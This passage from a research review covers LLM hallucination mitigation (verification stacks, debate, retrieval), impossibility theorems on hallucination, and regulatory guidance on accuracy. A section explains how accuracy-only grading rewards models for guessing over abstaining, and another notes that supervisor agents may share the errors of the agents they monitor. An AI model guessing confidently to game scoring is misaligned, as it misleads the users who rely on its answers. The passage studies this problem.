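Disagreement between the two checkers helps identify which claims a person should review. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of 300 claims that the first checker had accepted. The physician found errors in three of those 11, compared with two of 89 undisputed claims. At those rates, a doctor who reviewed the 37 disputed claims in every 1,000 accepted claims would find about ten errors, and about 22 more would remain among the 963 undisputed claims.

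*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (2025) reports another ablation, which removed steps from a chain in which a model checks its own claims without documents. The hallucination rate was 20% without the step that splits the answer into claims and 17% without the verification step. Splitting the answer therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as verifying the claims.

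### The 53% reduction in *Trust but Verify*

*Trust but Verify* (Osama, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) reports a large effect from a system that searches for drug bans. The researchers wrote 103 multiple-choice questions whose most plausible answer is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a severe warning. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks. A single model plays every role. It proposes a treatment, extracts the drug's name, and judges from a web search whether the drug is still safe to recommend. If not, the model tries another option, up to three times, and then declines to answer.

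The five models tested recommended an unsafe drug on 90–99% of the questions without the system and on 36–41% with it. The paper's summary figure of "approximately 53%" matches the smallest of the five drops in percentage points; the largest was 63 points. Relative to each model's starting rate, the drops were 57–64%.

The experiment does not show which layer produced the gain, because it compares the whole system with a single prompt. With that prompt, the model was told to name the correct option. In the full system, after a drug had failed the check, the model could state that no safe option existed. Being allowed to refuse may account for part of the improvement. The questions also cannot reveal needless refusals, since a system that refused all 103 would get a perfect safety score. The system still failed to stop more than a third of the unsafe recommendations. Between 14% and 26% of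 the calls to its components failed, which may explain some of these misses.

### Whether the layers fail together

Suppose that 10% of a system's claims are wrong and that each check catches half of the errors it sees. If three checks fail independently, the share that remains is

10% × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25%

If all three checks catch the same half of the errors, the error rate falls to 5%, and more checks of the same kind don't lower it further. The middle column of the table assumes that 30% of the errors are undetectable by any check. Each check still catches half of all the original errors, which is about 71% of the detectable ones.

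| Number of checks | Independent | 30% of errors invisible to all | All catch the same half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 3.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 3.2% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 3.0% | 5% |

Safety engineers often compare protective layers to slices of Swiss cheese. An accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains. Combining layers works well if they fail independently, but language models often fail in the same places.

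Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The nine verdicts were worth about as much as two independent ones. Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

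The most direct evidence on fact-checking comes from *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026), which changed a number or a name in true statements and asked three small models, without documents, whether each statement was true. For 15.9% of the statements with a false number, all three models answered "true", about three times the 5.1% expected if their errors were independent. For false names, the rate was 3.1%, which is 18 times the expected rate. These percentages cover only errors that GPT-4o, a stronger model, could detect, so the statements were not impossible to judge.

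When the same three models received a trusted reference text, they no longer accepted any of these statements unanimously. The evidence therefore supports something close to the shared case when every check relies on parametric memory, and closer to the independent case when a check uses a reliable document. But the panel did worse with references on statements that contradicted themselves, accepting 42 of 300, compared with four without references. A check against documents therefore cannot simply replace a check of the logic.

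The three runs in the cardiology test look almost perfectly independent. If one run finds 36–41% of the errors, three independent runs should find 73–80%, and these found 71–80%. These results probably make the method look better than it is. Each run started from a new draft, so a run may be counted as missing an error that its draft did not contain, and the list of 59 errors includes only those that at least one run found.

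According to *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026), it is still an open question whether the protective layers around AI agents fail independently enough. The review notes that models acting as judges do especially badly on wrong answers with elaborate explanations. In one experiment, such explanations raised the rate of confident misjudgements from 1.5% to 7.9%. A later layer may therefore be more likely to accept an error if an earlier layer has given an elaborate explanation for it.

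Independent checks also remove more correct claims than identical ones do. If each of three checks wrongly rejects 5% of correct claims, and a single rejection removes a claim, independent checks remove 14% of the correct claims, while identical checks remove 5%.

### How errors travel through agents

An agent carries out a task in steps, and the result of one step becomes the input to the next. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, the final result is right with a probability of

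0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

If each step of a task is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, a five-step task succeeds 77% of the time and a 20-step task 36% of the time. If a check finds and repairs half of the errors at each step, the five-step task succeeds 88% of the time.

Mishra and colleagues describe how an agent's working memory passes errors on. When the agent reaches an interim conclusion *c*ₜ, the software adds it to the memory *M*ₜ:

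*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ ∪ {*c*ₜ}

This step does not test whether the conclusion is true. Suppose the agent in the earlier ciprofloxacin example wrongly concludes that the most common form of resistance involves an enzyme other than DNA gyrase. Its next search may return accurate passages about drugs that target the wrong enzyme. A faithfulness check would approve each statement about those drugs, because the passages support it. To catch the mistake, the system would have to check the interim conclusion before using it.

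Hallucinations can decrease as agents in a chain revise an answer. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score, on a scale from 0 to 1, decreased from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, and the researchers suggest that repeated rewriting can weaken or compress correct content.

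These agents were all revising an answer to the same question, so each had a chance to correct it. An agent that has already searched for the wrong enzyme can correct that mistake only if it returns to the earlier step. The five-step calculation is a better guide to tasks like the enzyme search.

### Calls, tokens and delay

The table compares the extra work each method requires. The figures come from different tasks and models, so they show only rough scale and can't be used to rank the methods.

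| Method | Extra work | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | One search and a longer prompt | Up to about 5,000 tokens for ten passages of 512 tokens |
| Chain-of-Verification | Separate prompts to plan, answer and revise | 3 to 23 calls in total for ten verification questions |
| Debate, ten agents and three rounds | Every agent reads the others' answers | 17,401–28,631 tokens per exam question, against 6,170–12,831 when the agents revise alone |
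| The cardiology stack | Claim-by-claim checks and rewriting | About 33,000 tokens read and 1,400 written per final answer |

Most of the tokens used in a debate are ones the agents read. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's test on hard exam questions, the team of Qwen agents read 15,089 tokens per question and wrote 2,312. When the agents revised alone, they wrote slightly more (2,779) but read only 3,391.

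Combined methods can be cheap to run. The cardiology stack cost 1.65 US cents per final answer, partly because the cheap model did most of the reading. Running it three times per question would cost about five cents. A company that answers a million questions a month would pay about $16,500 for single runs or $49,500 for triple runs, excluding any human review.

Delay is harder to reduce because verification has to wait for the draft and the questions, and each round of debate has to wait for the one before. Few studies measure this delay, but Ferreira and colleagues found that debate took 1.6 times as long as a vote. Osama and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated checks slow the system down but give no times. They limit the delay by sending only medical questions through the safety check.

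### Correct content lost

Checks also damage correct answers. In the cardiology test, the checker rejected 75 distinct claims that agreed with the guidelines. Rewriting turned 15 of them into errors and weakened another 17. Showing the rejected claim and the passage to a person, instead of rewriting automatically, would avoid this damage but take more staff time.

Using fewer reference checks can make a system reject more true statements. Zhou and Lin tested a system that looked up references only for statements the three models had already accepted from memory. It needed 50–62% fewer calls with references than checking everything, and it still blocked every statement with a false number or name. However, it accepted only 58–64% of the true statements, because the models had wrongly rejected the rest from memory. A system that checked every statement against a reference accepted all the true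 ones.

The losses were greater when the system had to find its own references. Zhou and Lin used a simple keyword search on 190 true and 190 false scientific claims. With three retrieved sentences per claim, the system accepted 4 false claims instead of 40, but it also accepted only 62 true claims instead of 113. It lost 51 true claims to stop 36 false ones, which is worthwhile only if accepting a false claim does at least 1.4 times as much harm as rejecting a true one.

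## Whether hallucinations can be eliminated in principle

Every combination of methods tested so far leaves some errors. Researchers have proved several theorems that bear on whether better engineering could remove the rest, and these seem to contradict one another. Much of the conflict disappears once one separates three claims that people often run together:

- No system can answer every possible question correctly.
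- A system can avoid all errors only by declining to answer some questions.
- Present methods leave errors, including on questions that a system could have answered correctly.

Mathematicians can prove the claims about answering every question and about declining to answer, but only experiments can show what hallucinations remain with current methods. A proof that no system can answer every question correctly does not show how often a chatbot will get a drug dose wrong.

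### A truth that defeats every model on a list

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a program that takes any string of text and always returns a string. They define the truth as a function *f* that a program can compute and that gives each input exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, at least one of its outputs differs from the output of *f* for the same input.

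The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor developed to compare infinite sets. It starts with a table that has a row for each model at each stage of its training and a column for each possible question. It then defines the correct answer to question 1 to differ from the answer in row 1, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from the answer in row 2, and so on down the diagonal. A small invented example shows the result.

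| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Correct answer | no | no | yes |

Each model gets at least one question wrong, and the same construction works for an infinite list of models. If answers can be any string, the correct answer to question 10 can differ from the answers of the first ten models, the correct answer to question 11 from those of the first eleven, and so on. Model 10 is then wrong on question 10 and every later question, so each model makes infinitely many errors.

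A single list can contain every model that runs in polynomial time, which means roughly that its computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Xu and colleagues place all existing language models on this list. Adding parameters or training data only produces another model on the same list.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers in terms of the models' answers, and there is no reason to think that birthdays or court rulings follow such a pattern. It also requires infinitely many questions, since a program could store the correct answers to any finite set in a table. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result reveals little about probabilities and does not cover errors on problems within a model's computing ability. Most errors in product audits are of that kind. Their conclusion that models must not make safety-critical decisions without outside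 aids may be good advice, but it needs evidence about error rates, which the theorem does not provide.

Some of their other examples are less contrived. Listing every string of *n* characters from a two-letter alphabet takes 2ⁿ steps, so for *n* = 50 the list has more than 10¹⁵ entries and no chatbot can finish it. If P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved, polynomial-time models also cannot always decide whether some of a given set of integers add up to a given total. A model will sometimes be wrong if it has to answer such questions, but it could instead reply that the task is too large.

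### The price of never being wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple counterexample to the claim that every system must hallucinate. A program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could answer questions in the database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, do calculations such as 3 + 8, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use as a chatbot.

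The two papers conflict partly because they count abstentions differently. Under Xu and colleagues' formal definition, "I don't know" is a hallucination whenever *f* gives another answer. But in their discussion, they accept that a model may decline any number of questions, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates.

In *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asks how many questions an error-free system must decline. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so a system forced to answer yes or no must sometimes be wrong. Allowing the system to abstain removes this obstacle but creates a different one.

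A formal theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication proves some statements, refutes others and leaves the rest open. Suppose a system should answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, and may abstain on the open ones. It could search all possible proofs one by one, and would eventually find any proof or refutation that exists. But the search would never end on an open statement, so a system that always replies has to give up at some point. No computable rule for giving up is right in every case. If the system never makes an error, it must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory settles.

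The obstacle depends on the subject. An algorithm can decide every statement in arithmetic with addition alone, although Xu and colleagues note that its running time grows doubly exponentially with the statement's length. Imamura also stresses that the theorem concerns the worst case and does not estimate hallucination rates. The theorem does not show that a medical chatbot would have to decline many ordinary questions to be safe.

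Deciding when to abstain can be easier than answering correctly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied Kalai and colleagues' paper, gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can decline to answer, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. This may help explain why a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, had one of the lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience.

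### Infinitely many errors can be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept that a model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but point out that people may almost never enter those inputs. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and all the others wrongly makes infinitely many errors, but its hallucination rate is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

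The hallucination rate can provably be brought as close to zero as one likes, whatever the correct answers are, with enough training data of the right kind. The proof uses a deliberately crude program that stores every question and answer in its training data. If a question is stored, the program returns its answer; otherwise it returns a blank. With enough data, the stored questions will include nearly every short one, and very long questions are rare, so the program rarely returns a blank.

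This result is limited in practice because it assumes that all the training answers are acceptable and that the training questions come from the same distribution as users' questions. The second assumption is unrealistic when people ask about last week's news. The result also requires an impossibly large amount of data, covering nearly all strings up to the chosen length. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that no algorithm can manage with much less data in the worst case without assumptions about the structure of language.

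They successfully use the memoriser to show that the diagonal argument cannot explain the errors people actually encounter, though they do not recommend the memoriser itself. Whether a small error rate is negligible is a separate question. They compare it to the tiny risk of losing data that engineers accept in information theory, but concede that the answer can depend on the application. If the memoriser's blank replies counted as abstentions, it would never hallucinate.

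### Facts that appear only once

A statistical argument gives a more useful limit, because it covers ordinary facts and predicts a rate of hallucination. It applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) considers arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. A model can learn the rules of spelling or arithmetic from examples and apply them to new cases, but facts about other people's meals do not help it work out who ate that sandwich.

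Kalai and colleagues explain the errors by linking two tasks, writing statements and judging whether statements are valid. Imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements and half are randomly chosen plausible falsehoods. Any language model can take this test if one accepts the statements to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|, where *E* is the set of plausible falsehoods and |*E*| is their number. If *V* is the set of valid statements, then

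error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model writes statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in its training text. Training to predict text pushes δ towards zero.

Suppose the model has to give the birthday of someone who does not appear in its training data, and assigns each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold, so the test rejects them all. It therefore classifies the false statements correctly and the true ones incorrectly, which is an error rate of 50%. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives a writing error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A random guess is wrong 364 times out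 of 365, which is also 99.7%.

The next step is to estimate how many facts are missing from the training data, using the Good–Turing method. If we remove one birthday mention at random, the remaining text still contains that person's birthday unless this was its only mention. The share of birthday mentions that are the only one for their person therefore estimates how often a new mention will give a birthday that the data don't contain.

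If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The errors need not fall on the facts that appear once, because the model may remember those. They fall mainly on facts that it has never seen. For birthdays, the full bound of Kalai and colleagues is

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* is the share that appear once. It holds with a probability of at least 99%. With 100 million examples, *s* = 20% and perfect calibration, the minimum is 18%. They also prove that a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% is possible in this case, so 20% is close to the best that such a model can do.

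The bound assumes that the training text contains no errors and that users ask about people in the same proportions as the text mentions them. Real data contain mistakes, which could make the hallucination rate higher. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirmed the link between facts that appear once in the training text, calibration and hallucination.

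A low bound does not guarantee a low error rate. The titles of books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so the bound for them should be close to zero. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles, a problem that a better model or a database could solve.

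Kalai and Vempala's framework also defines facts narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a fact in this framework is a statement that can occur in the source of the training text. By this definition, a model trained only on Wikipedia hallucinates if it writes anything absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true. If a model is meant to reason its way to new conclusions, the definition would count some of its correct conclusions as errors.

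The bound also does not show that finished chatbots must hallucinate. It includes the miscalibration term δ, so it allows a model to hallucinate less if the model is miscalibrated in this technical sense. A base model imitates text whose writers usually give the date when they mention a birthday, so it writes a date. Later training can teach it to write "I don't know" far more often than that text does. GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions got worse during this later training. Kalai and Vempala state that their result does not make hallucination inevitable.

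### Why tests reward guessing

Even if later training can teach models to abstain, they still guess, which Kalai and colleagues blame on the way developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses someone's birthday at random will be right about once in 365 tries. Over 36,500 such questions, it would score 100 points on average, while a model that always answered "I don't know" would score none.

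A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points and the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table shows the expected score from answering.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
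| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 | −8.97 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, answering never scores worse than abstaining. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience, a model should answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 points raise this threshold to 75% and 90%.

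Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may score a response that admits ignorance lower than a fair response containing hallucinations. This can greatly affect rankings based on accuracy. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of questions correctly, compared with 16.0% for GPT-5 mini. But o4-mini answered 76.8% of the questions wrongly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5 mini.

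The 2026 paper also tests how accuracy scores discourage a simple safeguard. Each of four models answered the SimpleQA questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table gives percentages of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the rounded published scores.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
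|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude Opus 4.5. But every model also lost correct answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can guess when a mistake carries no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. When the researchers did this, the models abstained more as the penalty rose, and the check improved the scores at every penalty. But without the check, all four models still overestimated how often they were right, and at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question.

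Guessing is provably the best strategy under this kind of grading, but the evidence that grading is the main reason chatbots guess is less direct. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding only correct final answers in reinforcement learning favours models that always commit to an answer. The paper cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, but that average covers only two pairs of models.

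Even with better grading, a chatbot has to infer from the question how serious a mistake would be, because users rarely say. It should be more cautious when someone asks about an elevator's weight limit than when someone asks what an acronym stands for.

### What follows for checking, debate and retrieval

The limit on answering every question correctly also applies to Chain-of-Verification and debate, because a model that checks its own draft is still one program that turns a question into an answer, and so is a group of models that debate or vote. Xu and colleagues conclude that neither self-checking prompts nor combinations of models can eliminate hallucination. Like the original theorem, this rules out answering every conceivable question correctly but leaves open how far the methods can reduce errors on real ones.

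Both methods can reduce hallucinations further if the system may abstain. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, instructing it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. No date had a majority, but the disagreement is a clear sign that the model was guessing. If three agents each picked a date at random, at least two would agree less than 1% of the time, so a system that answers only when two agree would decline almost all such questions. It would still pass on any false belief that the agents share, and the 9–20% of wrong answers that survived the two-answer check include such errors.

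Xu and colleagues consider their main theorem inapplicable to models that use outside knowledge, such as retrieved documents, because these models receive information about the truth that was not in their training examples. Imamura's theorem still applies to retrieval from a fixed collection of documents, because the retriever, model and documents together form one program, and the theorem covers any program regardless of how it works inside. Retrieval therefore cannot make a system right about everything either, though it is not usually deployed for that purpose.

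Retrieval helps mainly with facts that the training data lack, such as a person's birthday. The retriever can supply the date, and the system can abstain when no document gives it. Kalai and Vempala's analysis even supports looking facts up in a database built only from the training data, because a database keeps every title stored in it. But when a search finds nothing useful, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still encourages the system to guess.

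Kalai and Vempala find no clear statistical reason why a model must be unfaithful to the documents it is given. If a checker can tell that the document does not support a claim, the system can remove the claim from its answer. Current detectors cannot do this reliably, and the small model in the hospital test sometimes hallucinated even with the right package inserts in its prompt. None of these theorems explains such errors or sets a minimum for them, so better models and checkers may be able to keep reducing them.

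## What regulators say about these methods and why they expect a remaining risk

The theorems set no minimum error rate for real products, so regulators who expect some hallucinations to remain rely on other reasons. Data protection authorities explain their reasons most fully, because the law they enforce requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. They discuss retrieval in detail and step-by-step reasoning briefly, but they do not discuss Chain-of-Verification or multi-agent debate when they write about accuracy.

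### The accuracy principle

Personal data is information about an identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, requires such data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate for the purpose they serve.

The UK's version of the GDPR, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces, contains the same principle but does not define accuracy. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of the ICO's January 2026 report on AI agents, cites the Data Protection Act 2018, which defines "inaccurate" as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

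The principle covers far fewer errors than most hallucination tests do, because it applies only to personal data. A chatbot produces inaccurate personal data if it tells an employer that a named applicant has no degree when she has one. A wrong heating value for coal coke does not breach the principle, because the error is not about a person.

A lower error rate may not satisfy the principle. Suppose a company uses a model to summarise the files of 10,000 customers, and retrieval cuts the share of summaries containing a false statement about the customer from 5% to 1%. The number of people affected falls from 500 to 100, but each of those 100 still has a right to a correction. Regulators use the term "statistical accuracy" for how often a system's outputs are correct, while the legal principle also covers whether the information about a particular person is correct.

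The law also requires only reasonable steps, not perfection. A low error rate can help a company show that it chose a suitable system, but the company also needs a way to find and correct the remaining errors. It must do more when the stakes are higher. A 1% error rate may be acceptable if an employee checks every summary against the file, but it would be hard to defend if the company used the summaries to decide who gets a loan.

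Faithfulness to the documents is not enough, because a summary that repeats an outdated debt from a customer's file is still inaccurate personal data.

In May 2024, a joint taskforce of the EU's data protection authorities applied the accuracy principle to ChatGPT in a preliminary report. It accepted that warning users about possible errors helps prevent misunderstandings, but found that such warnings were not enough to comply with the principle. The taskforce assessed ChatGPT as it was then, and its finding concerned warnings rather than retrieval. The legal point still holds, because a warning does not correct the false statement.

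### UK regulators on agents, retrieval and reasoning

The ICO accepts that RAG, chain of thought and further training for a particular setting can make language models more accurate. But it cautions that models still predict text by probability and "don't logically deduce findings from the world and through reason", so they continue to invent or misinterpret facts.

It expects agents to make the problem worse through "cascading hallucinations". An agent that invents a plausible detail can save it in a database or pass it to another agent. Suppose an agent at an insurance company misreads a letter and records that a customer once committed fraud. A second agent might use the record to raise the customer's premium, and a third might use it to reject a claim. Each step an agent takes without supervision also removes a chance for an employee to notice the mistake.

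The ICO has the same concern about errors in an agent's memory, where one false entry can affect many later decisions. Resetting the agent's stored preferences easily removes some errors, but others may require changes to the model.

The ICO comes closest to discussing multi-agent debate when it suggests that several agents, each trained for one task, might be more accurate than a single general one. It adds that such a system makes it harder to see what data the agents use and where they make decisions. Agents in a debate all answer the same question instead of dividing up the work, but the concern seems to apply to them too. If five agents discuss an applicant's qualifications and each writes three answers, the company has to search 15 answers to find where a mistake started.

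The ICO also expects that organisations with many agents may need "supervisor agents" to monitor them. It does not discuss whether a supervisor would miss the same errors as the agents it monitors. This is a danger if they use similar models, given that Kohli found nine models' verdicts to be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

None of this is legally binding, and the ICO states that reports in this series "are not guidance or formal regulatory expectations". Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, suggests that the report may still indicate the regulator's future direction. Organisations must still comply with data protection law, and the ICO stresses that they remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or build into their systems.

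The ICO also belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), with the regulators for competition, financial services and communications. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published on 31 March, opens with a warning not to read it as current or future policy. The paper discusses hallucinations but does not name RAG, CoVe or debate.

The DRCF discusses hallucinations under possible harm to consumers, not in its overview of emerging risks. It warns that an agent's training data, memory of earlier sessions, changing picture of the task and outside tools may together lead to biased or false outputs. Companies and other organisations the regulators consulted gave the example of an agent that misinforms a customer about a price. Some also warned that one agent's error can spread through connected systems until nobody can tell where it began or who is responsible.

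Industry respondents told the DRCF that they could not realistically monitor every step of a multi-agent system, and proposed checking outputs and outcomes instead. This takes less work, but it can miss a false interim conclusion, such as the wrong enzyme in the earlier ciprofloxacin example.

The four regulators favour clear thresholds at which an agent must ask a person for approval. They also recognise "consent fatigue", in which users tire of the requests and start to approve them automatically. An approval step therefore offers less protection if the agent asks too often.

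The competition regulator had published a paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), three weeks earlier. It warns that language models may fabricate information and that such errors can be harmful when an agent acts alone, for example by changing a contract. It proposes careful limits on what agents do, testing and human oversight, but its discussion of errors mentions no technique for reducing hallucinations.

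### The German guidance on RAG

The Datenschutzkonferenz, the joint body of Germany's data protection authorities, examined RAG much more closely in its October 2025 guidance. The authorities assume that an organisation runs the whole system on its own computers and searches its own documents, some of which contain personal data. Ideally, every fact in an answer comes from the documents and the model supplies only the wording. The authorities concede in a footnote that current systems do not always achieve this. Answers can include facts from the model's training, and the organisation may then need further safeguards.

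They conclude that RAG can reduce hallucinations and inaccurate personal data but cannot eliminate them. The next table shows the four weak points they identify and what they advise.

| Weak point | What can go wrong | What the authorities advise |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Incomplete or outdated documents lead to incorrect answers | Check regularly that the documents are reliable, current and complete |
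| Preparation | Stray text and badly cut chunks reduce the quality of the retrieved context | Clean the text, keep units of meaning together, and remove or anonymise unnecessary personal data |
| Embedding model | A model with little training in the language of the documents may find less relevant chunks | Choose a model that suits the documents, such as one trained on German text |
| Language model | The model may repeat what it learned in training and disregard a document that contradicts it | Instruct the model to answer only from the sources, and add other safeguards if necessary |

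The authorities say an organisation that connects its system to someone else's database must check that it may lawfully use the data, and that both the data and the resulting answers are suitable and correct. They think systems that search the web usually fail these requirements. An organisation that combines internal and external sources may have to prioritise the internal ones.

They also point out that searching by similarity can miss relevant passages. Suppose chapter 2 of a staff handbook says that managers may approve unpaid leave, and chapter 9 says that employees on temporary contracts need approval from head office. A question about unpaid leave may retrieve the rule without the exception, because the second passage is mainly about contracts. The authorities mention agents that search several times as an attempt to solve this.

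RAG has advantages beyond accuracy. The organisation can restrict each document to certain employees, which is impossible for information in a model's weights. It can also log which chunks the model received, so that an employee can check which text the model may have used in an answer. The log does not show how the model turned those chunks into an answer, or why the embedding model assigned each chunk its vector.

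The same division applies to people's rights over their data. If a customer asks a company to correct her address, the company can change the document and replace the chunk and vector in the database. But if the model learned her old address in training, the address remains in the weights. The authorities describe applying such rights to language models as a largely unsolved problem, and RAG does not solve it.

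A true statement can also cause legal trouble. The GDPR generally requires organisations to use personal data only for the purposes for which they collected it. The authorities warn that a model may link personal data from the documents with personal data in its weights, and that the answer might not show this. Suppose an employer asks for a summary of an employee's training courses, and the model adds from its weights that she once stood for election. Even if this is true, it is a faithfulness error and may breach the GDPR rule. An organisation therefore has a legal reason to test for faithfulness even when factuality is not in doubt.

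Because RAG takes its facts from documents, the authorities suggest that an organisation may be able to use a small model, which may memorise less personal data and is easier to run on the organisation's own computers. But smaller models can be much worse at sticking to the documents, as the smallest Llama 2 model was in RAGTruth, and the authorities do not fully explore this trade-off. Today's small models may do better, so the authorities' advice to check and document a model's suitability is important.

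The guidance explains binding duties under the GDPR, although it is not itself legislation. An organisation needs a legal ground for converting personal data into vectors and storing them, even if RAG makes its answers more accurate. Adding RAG also does not make an unlawfully trained model lawful. However, depending on the case, the authorities may count RAG as one of several risk-reducing measures when they assess whether an organisation may use a model.

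### The European Data Protection Supervisor and NIST

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) explains how the EUDPR, the regulation that binds those institutions, applies to generative AI. By design, the document prescribes no technical measures, and its chapter on accuracy names none of the three methods.

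The EDPS argues that even a model trained on representative, high-quality data may produce false information about people. Institutions should therefore monitor both the data that goes into a system and its output, including any inferences about people. If an outside company supplies the system, the institution must obtain contractual assurances and documentation about how the supplier ensured its data was accurate. Measures of statistical accuracy can indicate performance, but the EDPS notes that developers do not generally design them with data protection in mind. An institution that cannot maintain accuracy should reconsider using the system.

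In one of its examples, an institution uses generative AI to summarise job applicants' CVs. Staff first check that the CVs and diplomas are up to date, to find errors in the documents themselves. They then compare every summary with the originals, to find errors the model made in summarising them.

In another example, a company offers an institution a system that scores applications and suggests whom to interview. The institution decides not to use it, at least until there are clear signs that the risk of bias is gone and the system is more precise. The EDPS suggests that the institution could instead use a simple program that counts years of education or work experience. Such a program would not invent a diploma, although its rules or data could still be wrong.

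The EDPS describes its document as practical advice and instructions. The binding obligations come from the regulation, and the EDPS says it is not writing in its separate role under the EU's AI Act.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses risks beyond personal data in its generative AI profile of July 2024, a voluntary supplement to its AI risk management framework. NIST calls hallucinations "confabulations" and regards them as a natural result of how generative models work, because the models produce text that follows the statistical patterns of their training data. It also warns that a model may produce false reasoning or citations that appear to support a wrong answer, which can persuade people to trust it.

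NIST advises organisations to reassess a model's risks after they add RAG, and to check the sources and citations in its outputs both before release and during use. This is sensible advice for products like the legal research tools in the Stanford study, which sometimes cited real cases that did not support their claims.

### Which methods the regulators name

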